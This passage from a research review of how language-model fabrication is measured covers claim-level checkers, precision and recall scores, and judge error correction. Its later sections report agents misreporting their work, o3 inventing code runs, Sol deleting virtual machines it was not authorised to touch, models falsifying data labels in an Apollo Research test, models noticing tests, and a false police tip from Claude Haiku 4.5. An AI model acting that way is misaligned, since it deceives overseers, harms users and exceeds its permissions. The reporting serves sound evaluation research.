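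Part of the change comes from answer length. If every statement had the same independent chance of being supported as before training, answers with 11.7 statements would be fully supported about 32% of the time, so roughly half of the gain from the accuracy reward could come from shorter answers. Under the same assumption, answers with 36 statements would be fully supported 3% of the time, below the measured 10%. The coverage reward may therefore have produced more errors without making individual statements less reliable.

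The results with the mixed reward are better evidence that training made individual statements more accurate. At 24.9 statements per answer, the same calculation predicts 9%, but the measured share was 27%. A model can therefore learn to include more detail and still make fewer errors per statement.

Under the accuracy reward, a second model, based on Llama 8B, lost more detail. Its answers shrank from 19.4 factual statements to 8.6, and its coverage score fell from 36% to 16%. Wang and colleagues also adapted a reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) that gives answers extra credit for the number of supported statements they contain and for being preferred to an earlier answer. With this reward, the Llama-based model's coverage still fell to 22%, perhaps because the reward doesn't specify which information an answer needs.

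The follow-up did not test the models on short questions, so it can't show whether training on long texts also reduces provoked fabrication. UNCLE's results suggest that it might, since training on long answers also made Llama 3 8B admit uncertainty more often when asked directly.

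## Checking long texts claim by claim

Wang and colleagues reported the share of correct claims in a biography. The method they used counts every checkable statement in a text, including those the user never asked for, so it can catch spontaneous fabrications, which question-based benchmarks miss. How well it catches them depends on the prompt, which claims the checker leaves out, and how often the checker is wrong.

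### From a text to a score

Suppose a model writes in its history of Tarnholt: "The handsome town hall, designed by Miles Orrin, opened in 1874 and burned down in 1902." An evaluator would process the reply as follows:

1. Collect the whole reply, or record that the model declined to write one.
2. Split it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. This sentence makes three, about the architect, the opening and the fire. Each has to name the building, because nobody can check "It opened in 1874" alone.
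3. Discard anything uncheckable, such as the opinion that the hall is handsome.
4. Search for evidence on each claim, in an encyclopedia or on the web.
5. Label each claim. Suppose the sources confirm the year, name a different architect and never mention a fire. The year is then supported and the other two claims are unsupported.
6. Compute claim precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of checked claims. Here it is one third.

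The label "unsupported" applies to both the wrong architect and the fire, although the hall may really have burned down. Claim precision therefore depends on the sources as well as the model.

### FActScore and its successors

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) made this method widely known. Min and colleagues checked claims instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, using the prompt "Tell me a bio of [name]", and paid reviewers to check the claims against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. Wikipedia supported 42% of InstructGPT's claims, 58% of ChatGPT's and 71% of those from PerplexityAI, which searched the web. ChatGPT's figure fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems were less accurate later in the text, so Min and colleagues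 warned that short answers alone may not be an adequate test.

Annotators labelled about 10 to 16% of the facts as irrelevant to the prompt, often because they depended on an earlier false claim. These facts count as failures in the published scores. Excluding them would raise ChatGPT's score to about 65% and PerplexityAI's to about 85%, but it would also hide some spontaneous fabrication, since users rarely ask for irrelevant facts.

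Min and colleagues also automated the procedure, and estimated the human scores with an error of less than 2%. But in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the automated labels matched those of people with full internet access on only 70% of individual facts, mainly because the checker used a single Wikipedia page. For example, the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty does not list the director of the film *The Devil's Advocate*, so the checker marked a correct statement about the director as unsupported.

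In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies. They released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, a checker that searches the web. SAFE's verdicts matched people's on 84% of facts in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, but checking each reply took 28 minutes and cost 49 cents. Later checkers mostly try to reduce this time and cost, and *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several of them.

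| Checker | How it gathers and uses evidence |
|---|---|
| SAFE (2024) | Rewrites each claim to stand alone, drops irrelevant claims, runs five web searches for each of the rest |
| VeriScore (2024) | Extracts only checkable claims, reading the surrounding sentences, and searches the web |
| BAFE (2025) | Tries Wikipedia first, then one web search for each claim that Wikipedia does not support |
| VeriFastScore | Uses a small trained model to extract and check all claims in about one pass |
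| FaStFact | Skips some searches when it is confident, and reads longer passages as evidence |
| EAVer (2026) | Groups claims by subject, and searches only if it is unsure of a claim in the group |

Zhao and colleagues built BAFE, which matched human judgments on 89% of facts and took 7 minutes per reply. *EAVer* (2026) prompts a model to rate its confidence in every claim before it searches. This saves searches, but the model may never look up a false claim that it has high confidence in.

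Splitting a text into claims is more reliable than checking those claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual review of 410 extracted claims, which found that only one misstated the original text and that three claims had been missed. But the same text can be split accurately in more than one way. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran VeriScore twice on the same replies and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

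Companies now use these prompts to compare their own models. For its release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tested seven models without web access. Their average hallucination rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore's biographies, and from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts. The five models OpenAI tested with web access had rates from 1.0% to 5.7% on the biographies.

### Why precision needs a second score

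A biography that says only that its subject was a person has a claim precision of 100%. FActScore also leaves out replies in which the model declines to write anything, so a model can raise its score by attempting only easy subjects. To counter this, later evaluations add a recall term. If a reply makes *T* claims, of which *S* are supported, and the evaluator expects *K* supported claims, then

precision = S ÷ T

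recall = S ÷ K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows three replies with *K* set to 20.

| Reply | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Short history | 25 | 20 | 5 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| Long history | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 100% | 89% |

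The two-sentence reply no longer gets the highest score. But the long history scores the same as the short one, even though it has twice as many unsupported claims. Any 20 supported claims give full recall, whether or not they are the facts a reader needs.

Until a reply reaches *K* supported claims, F1@K equals 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*), the same kind of fraction as SimpleQA's F1 score. As with guessing on SimpleQA, adding a doubtful detail raises the score on average whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Including recall prevents a model from scoring well by saying little, but it can also reward the model for adding details that are probably false.

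Amatya and colleagues' results show how much these choices matter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with five methods meant to make it more factual. One method cut the model's biographies to an average of 0.6 claims, which gave it the highest precision (37%) but a recall of only 2%. On more general requests, the same model's precision was 10% if replies without claims counted as zero, and 78% if the researchers left those replies out. Changing *K* could also move F1@K by more than 10 points for identical replies.

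Some supported claims count towards precision even though they do not answer the request. Between 36% and 46% of the biographies from the models that wrote at length contained such claims. When Amatya and colleagues stopped crediting them, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general requests. These figures are upper limits, because people agreed with only 55% of the automatic decisions to remove a claim as irrelevant.

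### How length multiplies small error rates

If each claim has the same chance *p* of being true, independently of the others, a text with *n* claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − pⁿ. At 98% precision, a text of 40 claims has a 55% chance of containing a falsehood. At 99%, the chance is still 33%. Keeping it below 5% would require a precision of about 99.9%.

A model can therefore become more accurate without producing many more error-free texts. For its April 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but replies contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per reply. If "23% more likely to be correct" means that the share of false claims fell by 23%, these figures would fit, for example,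 a change from 30 claims per reply with 4% false to 37 with 3.1% false. The average number of false claims per reply would then fall only from 1.2 to 1.1.

Treating errors within a text as independent is a simplification, but it seems to be a fairly good one. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims by GPT-4o, and almost none between claims further apart. They also had the model continue biographies whose first sentence they had made false, for instance by changing the date of birth. The later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence. This conflicts less with the snowballing experiments than it seems to, because a wrong date of birth has little bearing on the rest of a biography, unlike a wrong profession, which can affect all of it.

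Differences between texts matter more, and Zhao and colleagues' correlation leaves them out because it measures each error against the average for its own text. Suppose 80% of a model's texts are about familiar subjects, with 99.5% precision, and 20% are about obscure ones, with 92%. Overall precision is still 98%. With 40 claims per text, 18% of the familiar texts and 96% of the obscure ones would contain at least one falsehood. That is 34% of all texts, compared with 55% if every text had 98% precision. Both cases average 0.8 false claims per text, but when precision varies, more of those claims occur in the same texts.

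### When the checker is wrong

Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label their long texts, and they tested this checker on material with known errors. One model rephrased Wikipedia passages, and then a model inserted 904 subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes, into 100 of them. The checker found 80.6% of the inserted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct items.

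Suppose this checker flags 25% of the items in a model's texts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting such rates with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (raw rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.25 − 0.158) ÷ (0.806 − 0.158) = 0.142

So about 14% of the items are fabricated. In a sample of 1,000 items, 142 would be fabricated. The checker would flag 114 of these and 136 of the 858 sound ones, which makes 250 flags, a raw rate of 25%. More than half of the flags would be false alarms. With a very unreliable model, the correction raises the rate instead, for example from 60% to 68%.

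The formula assumes that the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on the model's texts as it did in the audit. The share of false items can differ between the two, but the false items must be equally easy to recognise. Obeso and colleagues suspect that real fabrications are harder to check than altered Wikipedia passages. The result is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The corrected figure would be 21% if that rate were 10% instead of 15.8%, and 8% if it were 20%.

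A fabrication rate also depends on which items it includes. Obeso and colleagues' checker correctly labelled every planted error it listed, and missed only those it didn't list. If the 25% is a share of listed items, then about 11% of the listed items are fabricated. Adding the unlisted fabrications brings the share to about 13% of all items, assuming the checker listed every sound item. The difference from 14% is small, but an evaluator should say which items a rate includes.

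Even when the assumption holds, the correction needs enough human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points took about 200 human-labelled answers, no matter how many more the checker graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the checker's detection and false-alarm rates are close together. It adds that evaluators can reuse one audit for several models only if the checker's error rates are the same for each.

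*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that the checker's error rates must also refer to the same unit as the raw rate. If its mistakes were independent, a checker that falsely flags 15.8% of sound items would flag at least one item in 99.9% of fully accurate 40-item texts. Its item-level error rates therefore can't be used to correct the share of texts that contain an error. Very low raw rates, such as the rates near 1% that OpenAI reported, show that the checker rarely raised false alarms on those texts, but not how many falsehoods it missed.

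Amatya and colleagues measured VeriScore's reliability by having two of their team label 300 claims without seeing its decisions. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these figures applied to the untrained Llama model's biographies, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%. When the researchers checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. They concluded that choices like this affected the scores more than the training methods did.

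### Prompts that demand the details they count

Many of these tests have a more basic problem as measures of spontaneous fabrication, because their prompts provoke the details being checked, though only by asking for many of them. Wei and colleagues, for example, ended each LongFact prompt by asking for as many specific details as possible, such as "names of people, numbers, events, locations, dates, times". The evaluator then counts how many of those details are false.

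Obeso and colleagues demanded specific claims because they needed many fabrications to train probes on. This demand also pushes every model to make many claims, so comparisons depend less on how verbose each one is. But the resulting fabrication rate applies to models under pressure to be specific, and most users don't apply that pressure.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment on length is the closest evidence of what the pressure does. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 to 500 words, varying only the length. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of words, the longest biographies contained almost nine times as many false claims as the shortest.

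Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably. They first ruled out the length of the preceding text as the cause. A 200-word section on a person's career stayed about 92.5% accurate whether roughly 100 or 400 words came before it. They then compared 400 words on one topic, such as early life, with 400 words split between two topics. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics, presumably because the model could use the facts it recalled most reliably about each.

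Asking for names and dates could increase fabrication more than asking for length, because a model can fill space with generalities, but names and dates have to be specific. Naboulsi's results on citations are consistent with this, since asking for references raised fabrication much more than asking for a longer answer.

With a neutral prompt, such as "Tell me about Tarnholt", most of the remaining falsehoods would be spontaneous. Evaluators could also measure how many claims each model makes, since the prompt would no longer dictate the number. Precision would probably rise, and false claims per reply would fall even more because the replies would be shorter. Rankings might also change, because a prompt that asks for everything doesn't test whether a model can leave out claims it is likely to get wrong. However, replies from different models would cover different facts, which would make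 the models harder to compare, and an evaluator would need more replies to collect the same number of errors.

FActScore's biography prompt is already close to neutral, so its scores are a better measure of spontaneous fabrication than LongFact's. OpenAI's models made more errors on FActScore than on LongFact, but this doesn't show that the demand for details in LongFact's prompts is harmless, because FActScore includes many obscure people and LongFact mostly covers well-known topics. None of these studies ran the same prompts with and without the demand, although this would be simple to do.

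### Turning claims back into questions

Some methods avoid searching for evidence and test whether the model gives the same information again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applied this idea to biographies in 2024. The researchers split each biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. The model then answered the questions several times, without the biography. They grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated

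entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose a model says in ten attempts that the town hall opened in 1874 seven times, in 1878 twice and in 1881 once. The entropy is then 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. High entropy suggests that the model was guessing when it wrote the claim.

Fan and colleagues' method, interrogative uncertainty quantification, compares a model's text with its later answers. It also has the model write five replies to each request and counts how many support a given claim. A model can repeat the same invention in every reply, so the method combines this count with the contradictions between the claim and the later answers. It also treats a claim as more suspect if the model contradicted the claims just before it.

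The combined score separated true from false claims with an average AUC of 0.86 on biographies and 0.74 on LongFact, about 0.02 better than the best alternative on each. Removing the step that passes suspicion on to later claims lowered the average on biographies for four of the models only from 0.856 to 0.849, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that errors rarely spread far. The method is laborious. For GPT-4o, checking 485 replies involved 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 answers.

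Other methods leave the claim in its context. Obeso and colleagues cut a text just before a name or date, had the model continue it ten times, and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. This version of semantic entropy did worse than their probes, perhaps because a history can continue in many ways even when the model has learned the facts. They also asked a model, in the same conversation, whether a particular sentence it had written contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long texts.

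Separate questions give a clearer signal, but they test provoked answers rather than the claims a model volunteers in a long text. The UNCLE results suggest that a model may answer "I don't know" when asked for a date that it would confidently add to a biography. Fan and colleagues also excluded long replies in which the model declined to answer, so their scores apply only to texts in which it did answer.

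A question also has to assume part of the claim. "When did Edwin Crale become mayor of Tarnholt?" tests the date but assumes that Crale existed, while "Who was mayor of Tarnholt in 1921?" tests the name but assumes that there was a mayor. If the model gives the same invented answer each time, the claim looks reliable. Context can also be lost when claims are extracted. In the manual review, 13 of the 410 extracted claims made sense only with the surrounding sentences.

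These methods are therefore more useful for finding doubtful claims than for measuring spontaneous fabrication. They can indicate that a model is unsure who was mayor of Tarnholt, but an evaluator has to look at the original text to measure how often the model mentions a mayor without being asked.

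## Observation of systems in use

All the tests described so far use prompts that researchers wrote. Some people also see what language models do outside tests, much as nurses on a hospital ward hear what patients say between tests. They include the companies that run the models, readers of documents written with them, and users of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software.

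### Factual errors in real conversations

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing enabled. The table pairs each new model with the one OpenAI considers its predecessor.

| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply | Wrong claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
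| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |

(The last column follows from the others if the share of wrong claims is taken over all replies together.)

GPT-5 Thinking made about one wrong claim in every three replies, but fewer than one reply in 20 contained a major error. Most of its errors must therefore have been minor or concentrated in a few replies. Both rates count requested and volunteered claims together. An evaluator who has the conversations could separate them by checking each reply against the request.

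Four months later, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its replies contained a major error, according to the news site AIgazine's summary of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The first rate had dropped by three-quarters and the second had risen by half. The prompts, the grader or the model itself may have changed in between, so rates from different releases don't form a trend. In the December comparison, the new GPT-5.2 Thinking did better, with rates of 0.8% and 5.8%.

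OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, describes tests on three sets of harder prompts: conversations that call for many facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A model with web access checked the responses for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that these tests don't show how often users encounter errors, because it chose prompts on which models are most likely to fail.

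On the flagged conversations, OpenAI also counts how often a new model repeats the error the user reported. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the reported ones significantly less often. The two measures can differ because a model can stop making a known mistake and make a different one instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra improved on Sol by both measures, especially at settings that leave little time for reasoning.

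Samples of flagged conversations favour new models. They consist of conversations in which an older model went wrong, sometimes by chance, so even the same model would often do better on a second attempt. Users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks when the Tarnholt library closes will find out if the closing time is wrong, but may never check the founding date that the model added. Flagged conversations therefore probably contain too few spontaneous fabrications.

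### Replaying conversations with a new model

Another OpenAI method starts with a stored conversation. A new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for problems including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and false reports of completed work. This resembles observing patients on a ward, because the requests come from real users and the new model receives the entire earlier conversation.

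In July 2026, OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. Sol misrepresented its work about 30% less often and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. OpenAI tested several categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the smaller difference in particular could be due to chance. OpenAI also checked the method by comparing GPT-5.5's simulated replies with its real ones. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, although some of that error should cancel when both models are simulated.

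The method is least reliable for fabricated facts. In its April report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI saw an apparent increase in them but suspected that many were false alarms caused by removing personal information from the conversations. If a name is removed from the user's message, for example, a reply that uses it correctly could look invented. In July, OpenAI said that fabricated facts were very rare overall and that the judge was less precise in this category.

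A low rate here doesn't contradict the higher error rates in the GPT-5 figures. The judge relies on the model's reasoning text, so it can catch cases where that text includes an acknowledgment that there is no source, but the model's output states a fact anyway. It is more likely to miss a false date written without any sign of doubt, which may be the more common kind of fabrication.

Replaying conversations also raises a problem that Schnider and colleagues had with patients, because being watched may change behavior. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The judge flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, and Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Most of the serious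 category consists of harmful actions, such as deleting data without permission, so Astra's lower count is weak evidence about fabrication. Less serious problems, including overstated confidence and exaggerated success, occurred in 13.62% of tasks with Astra and 19.46% with Sol.

### Invented material in filings, papers and clinical notes

A fabrication can also come to light after someone has copied it into a document. In the New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer relied on six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and in June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The ruling quotes the prompts, which show what provoked the fabrications. The lawyer first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. It invented cases only after prompts such as "provide case law" and "show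 me more cases".

Those decisions were provoked fabrications. The lawyer later submitted what was supposed to be their text, also from ChatGPT, and one of these texts cited other decisions that did not exist. Removing any one of those citations would still leave the text of a decision, so under the rule in this report they are spontaneous fabrications inside a provoked one.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. By November 2025, it contained more than 500 cases. A ruling usually describes what was wrong with the filing but not what the lawyer or litigant typed into the chatbot. An invented citation could therefore look the same whether it was provoked by a request for supporting cases or added spontaneously when someone asked the chatbot to improve a draft.

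The database can't show how often chatbots invent cases either. Charlotin counts decisions in which a court addressed the problem, which leaves out inventions that nobody noticed or that a lawyer corrected before filing. The number of filings written with AI is also unknown, so the count can't be turned into a rate. Some errors are also easier to detect than others. Opposing lawyers have a good reason to look up citations, and an invented case is missing from legal databases. A false description of a real case takes longer to find because someone has to read the decision.

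Checks of research papers at least cover a known number of documents. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined more than 4,800 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. In January 2026 it reported about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 papers, about 1% of those it examined. This gives a rate per paper but not per use of a chatbot, because nobody knows how many authors used one for their references. The prompts are missing here too. Naboulsi's experiments suggest that requests for citations provoked many of these inventions, but a model can also change a correct reference while reformatting a bibliography.

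Software that drafts clinical notes offers a better record, since an evaluator can compare each note with what the doctor and patient said. Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that language models had written from transcripts of consultations. The clinicians judged that 1.47% of the sentences contained hallucinations, or roughly four hallucinated sentences in every ten notes of about 29 sentences each. They judged 44% of those sentences serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes came from experiments, so they don't show how many errors remain in patients' records after a doctor has reviewed a draft.

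An invented detail in a note can be provoked or spontaneous, depending on the instructions. If they require a section on the physical examination and the doctor did not examine the patient, a made-up finding is provoked because it fills a required field, like the invented moods in Usman's forms. If they ask only for a summary of the conversation, the same finding is spontaneous. Errors can also arise earlier, in the software that turns speech into text. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of transcripts by OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Transcription requires only the spoken words, so these additions are spontaneous by the trigger definition.

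### Agents that report work they have not done

Agents also report on their own work, which gives people more statements to check. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce tested a version of OpenAI's o3 that could not run code. The model claimed to have run programs, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When challenged about a number it had wrongly presented as prime, it blamed a copying mistake. People and AI agents were looking for such behaviour in these tests, so the results show that it could happen but not how common it was.

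If a user asks only for a prime number and the model also invents an account of how it found the number, that fabrication is spontaneous. Further questions can then provoke more fabrications to defend the first, as they did with the patient Henry.

The models of 2026 still misreport their work, though the newest ones do so less often. On coding tasks chosen to encourage misreporting, OpenAI found that Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra about matters such as completed actions, checks and access to tools. When a task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Both ratios are for the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI ran the tests without a standard instruction that discourages such behaviour in its own products, so users should see less of it.

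In the same report, OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. In a simulated research project, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When asked about the work afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims. Apollo cautions that Astra's outputs often mentioned being tested, so its low rate is not strong evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

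False reports in real use can be hard to classify. While OpenAI was using Sol for its own research, the model changed a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged this, Sol found that its script had been given the known answer. According to OpenAI's monitoring software, Sol knew it had not done the calculation. If so, the statement was closer to a lie than to a confabulation in the medical sense. It was a fabrication in either case. Whether it was provoked depends on whether the user had asked for verification, which the monitor's summary does not include.

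### Accurate tables and invented explanations

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a case in which a model mixed correct and invented material. On 3 September 2026, Sánchez was using Claude Fable 5 to help prepare a paper on how well AI agents answer questions about large collections of documents. The model produced accurate tables from the experiment's result files. In the same exchange, it misstated the purpose of one of the project's programs and wrongly said that the paper had no test of questions that require many steps. It also wrote a critique as a hostile reviewer, based on an unchecked assumption about how the compared models were arranged.

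Fable 5 used the same tone for the accurate and the invented parts. Sánchez noticed the problem because the model's descriptions of the experiment were inconsistent, and confirmed from the source documents that the invented claims were false. Fable 5 then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." That admission adds little evidence, because a model that has just been shown its mistakes has been cued to agree.

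At least one of the three claims may have been spontaneous. Sánchez probably requested the critique from a hostile reviewer, but it could have relied on the paper's real design. How to classify the other two claims depends on whether Sánchez had asked about the program and the tests. Sánchez offers the transcript to reviewers on request but doesn't publish it in full. Sánchez treats the episode as a single observation that can't be used to estimate how often fabrication occurs.

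The controlled part of the paper gives a further reason not to rely on a model's tone. Six leading models searched a folder of mostly irrelevant financial documents and stated how confident they were in each answer. By the original grading, they gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. But the grader had rejected some correct answers, and a provisional regrading lowered the share to about half.

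### Acting on a false memory

Schnider and colleagues classify a confabulation as spontaneous if the patient acts on it, and the same criterion can be applied to agents. An agent can store a false statement and use it in later steps, much as the woman with the suitcase acted on a false belief.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for this in records of agents that learn from failure. After each failed attempt at a task, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from several generations ago, and their tasks took place in a simulated household described in text. To find memories that had stopped changing, Dixit and colleagues calculated

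repetition rate = (later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) ÷ (all reflections after the first)

If an agent wrote 11 reflections and 7 of the last 10 were near-copies, its rate of near-copies would be 0.7. Of the 50 tasks that required any reflection, 16 had a rate of at least 0.5. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulation repeated the correct task at the start of each attempt.

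If these records are right, they closely match the clinical criterion, since the agent kept pursuing a task nobody had given it. But the false memories were provoked, because the system prompts for a reflection after every failure.

The records may be unreliable, though. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object for each task from the task's file name and compared it with logs published by other researchers. One would also expect a score of exactly zero in 121 if some logs had been matched with the wrong files, and the paper describes no check that rules this out. When they ran the 16 tasks again with a newer model, GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object.

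The evidence that false memories did harm is also limited. Without memory, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, whereas it had needed seven or eight attempts with memory. It did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts. Dixit and colleagues conclude that those tasks were too hard for the model with or without memory. But their table lists two to nine attempts for 12 of the 16 tasks in the original runs, which conflicts with their statement that the agent solved none within ten when it had memory. If the table is correct, memory may have helped more often than it hurt.

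The model wrote fewer false reflections when a program extracted the failed actions from the log and gave them to it, instead of leaving it to infer what had gone wrong. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86%, perhaps partly because the new prompt also restated the task. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, only one more than it had without any memory.

Harmful actions in real use are harder to judge by the clinical criterion. OpenAI reports that a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it ran the deletion on three others without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work. The summary of the incident fits two readings. Sol may have wrongly believed that these were the machines the user meant, or it may have picked substitutes to finish the job, in which case it exceeded its permission but did not necessarily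 believe anything false.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use. The police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, so even a company that studies its own models can take a long time to notice such an event.

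A false tip sent to the police is an action with possible consequences, but it meets the criterion only if the model first treated something invented about a murder as true and then contacted the police because of it. The model could instead have made up text to complete a form, perhaps because it took the website for part of a test. In that case, the tip itself would be the fabrication, and the model would not have acted on an earlier one. Whether the tip was provoked depends on whether the task called for a submission. The basic facts of the case settle neither question, so an investigator would need the model's instructions and everything it wrote before it submitted the form.

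## Evaluation designs that cover both kinds

Evaluators who write their own prompts know exactly what the model received, unlike readers of court rulings. Most test only one setting, but a few test suites cover several.

### HalluLens

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on three tasks. They define a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, so an answer that went out of date after training ended doesn't count. They used Wikipedia as a substitute for the training data, assuming that most models have trained on it.

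One task consists of 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes new questions from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation, so developers can't train their models on them. To keep the difficulty constant, Bang and colleagues sort the pages into ten bands by importance and draw 500 from each.

For the long texts, models respond to 250 requests that need at least a paragraph, such as describing the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. An automatic checker compares each claim with Wikipedia. These requests are more neutral than LongFact's, which ask for as many details as possible. However, these requests come only from the five easier bands, so the short questions and long texts cover different subjects.

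The remaining task consists of requests for information about things that don't exist. In 8,000 requests, the name is made from parts of the real names of animals, plants, bacteria or medicines. Another 1,950 requests are about businesses, events and products that language models invented, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse.

The table shows six of the models, all now old. The column for wrong answers among all questions follows from the published figures.

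| Model | Short questions declined | Wrong, of those answered | Wrong, of all questions | Unsupported claims in long texts | Invented things treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% | 29% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 51% | 19% | 35% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 12% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 8% | 55% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16% | 78% | 66% | 47% | 30% |
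| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 75% | 61% | 86% |

The three rankings agree only partly. GPT-4o wrote the most accurate long texts but came tenth at recognising invented things. Llama 3.1 8B came second at recognising invented things and tenth on long texts. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) is 0.62 between short questions and each of the other two tasks, and 0.48 between long texts and invented things. These figures are imprecise because there are so few models, and leaving out GPT-4o alone raises the 0.48 to 0.65.

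The correlations also depend on how refusals are counted. Bang and colleagues calculate the error rate on short questions as the share of attempted answers that are wrong. If wrong answers are divided by all questions instead, the correlation with the test on invented things rises to 0.84, while the correlation with the long-text test stays at about 0.58. Models that readily decline then score better on both question tests, which may be why those tests correlate more strongly with each other than with the long-text test.

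Some of the disagreement is probably measurement error. Automatic judgments matched people's about 96% of the time for short answers, but only 77% for claims in long texts. The suite also doesn't separate requested from volunteered claims in the long texts, so it can't measure how often models fabricate spontaneously.

### A newer model family on the same tests

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models trained in Switzerland, compares two generations of these models on HalluLens. Its figures come from a different judge, so they aren't comparable with those above.

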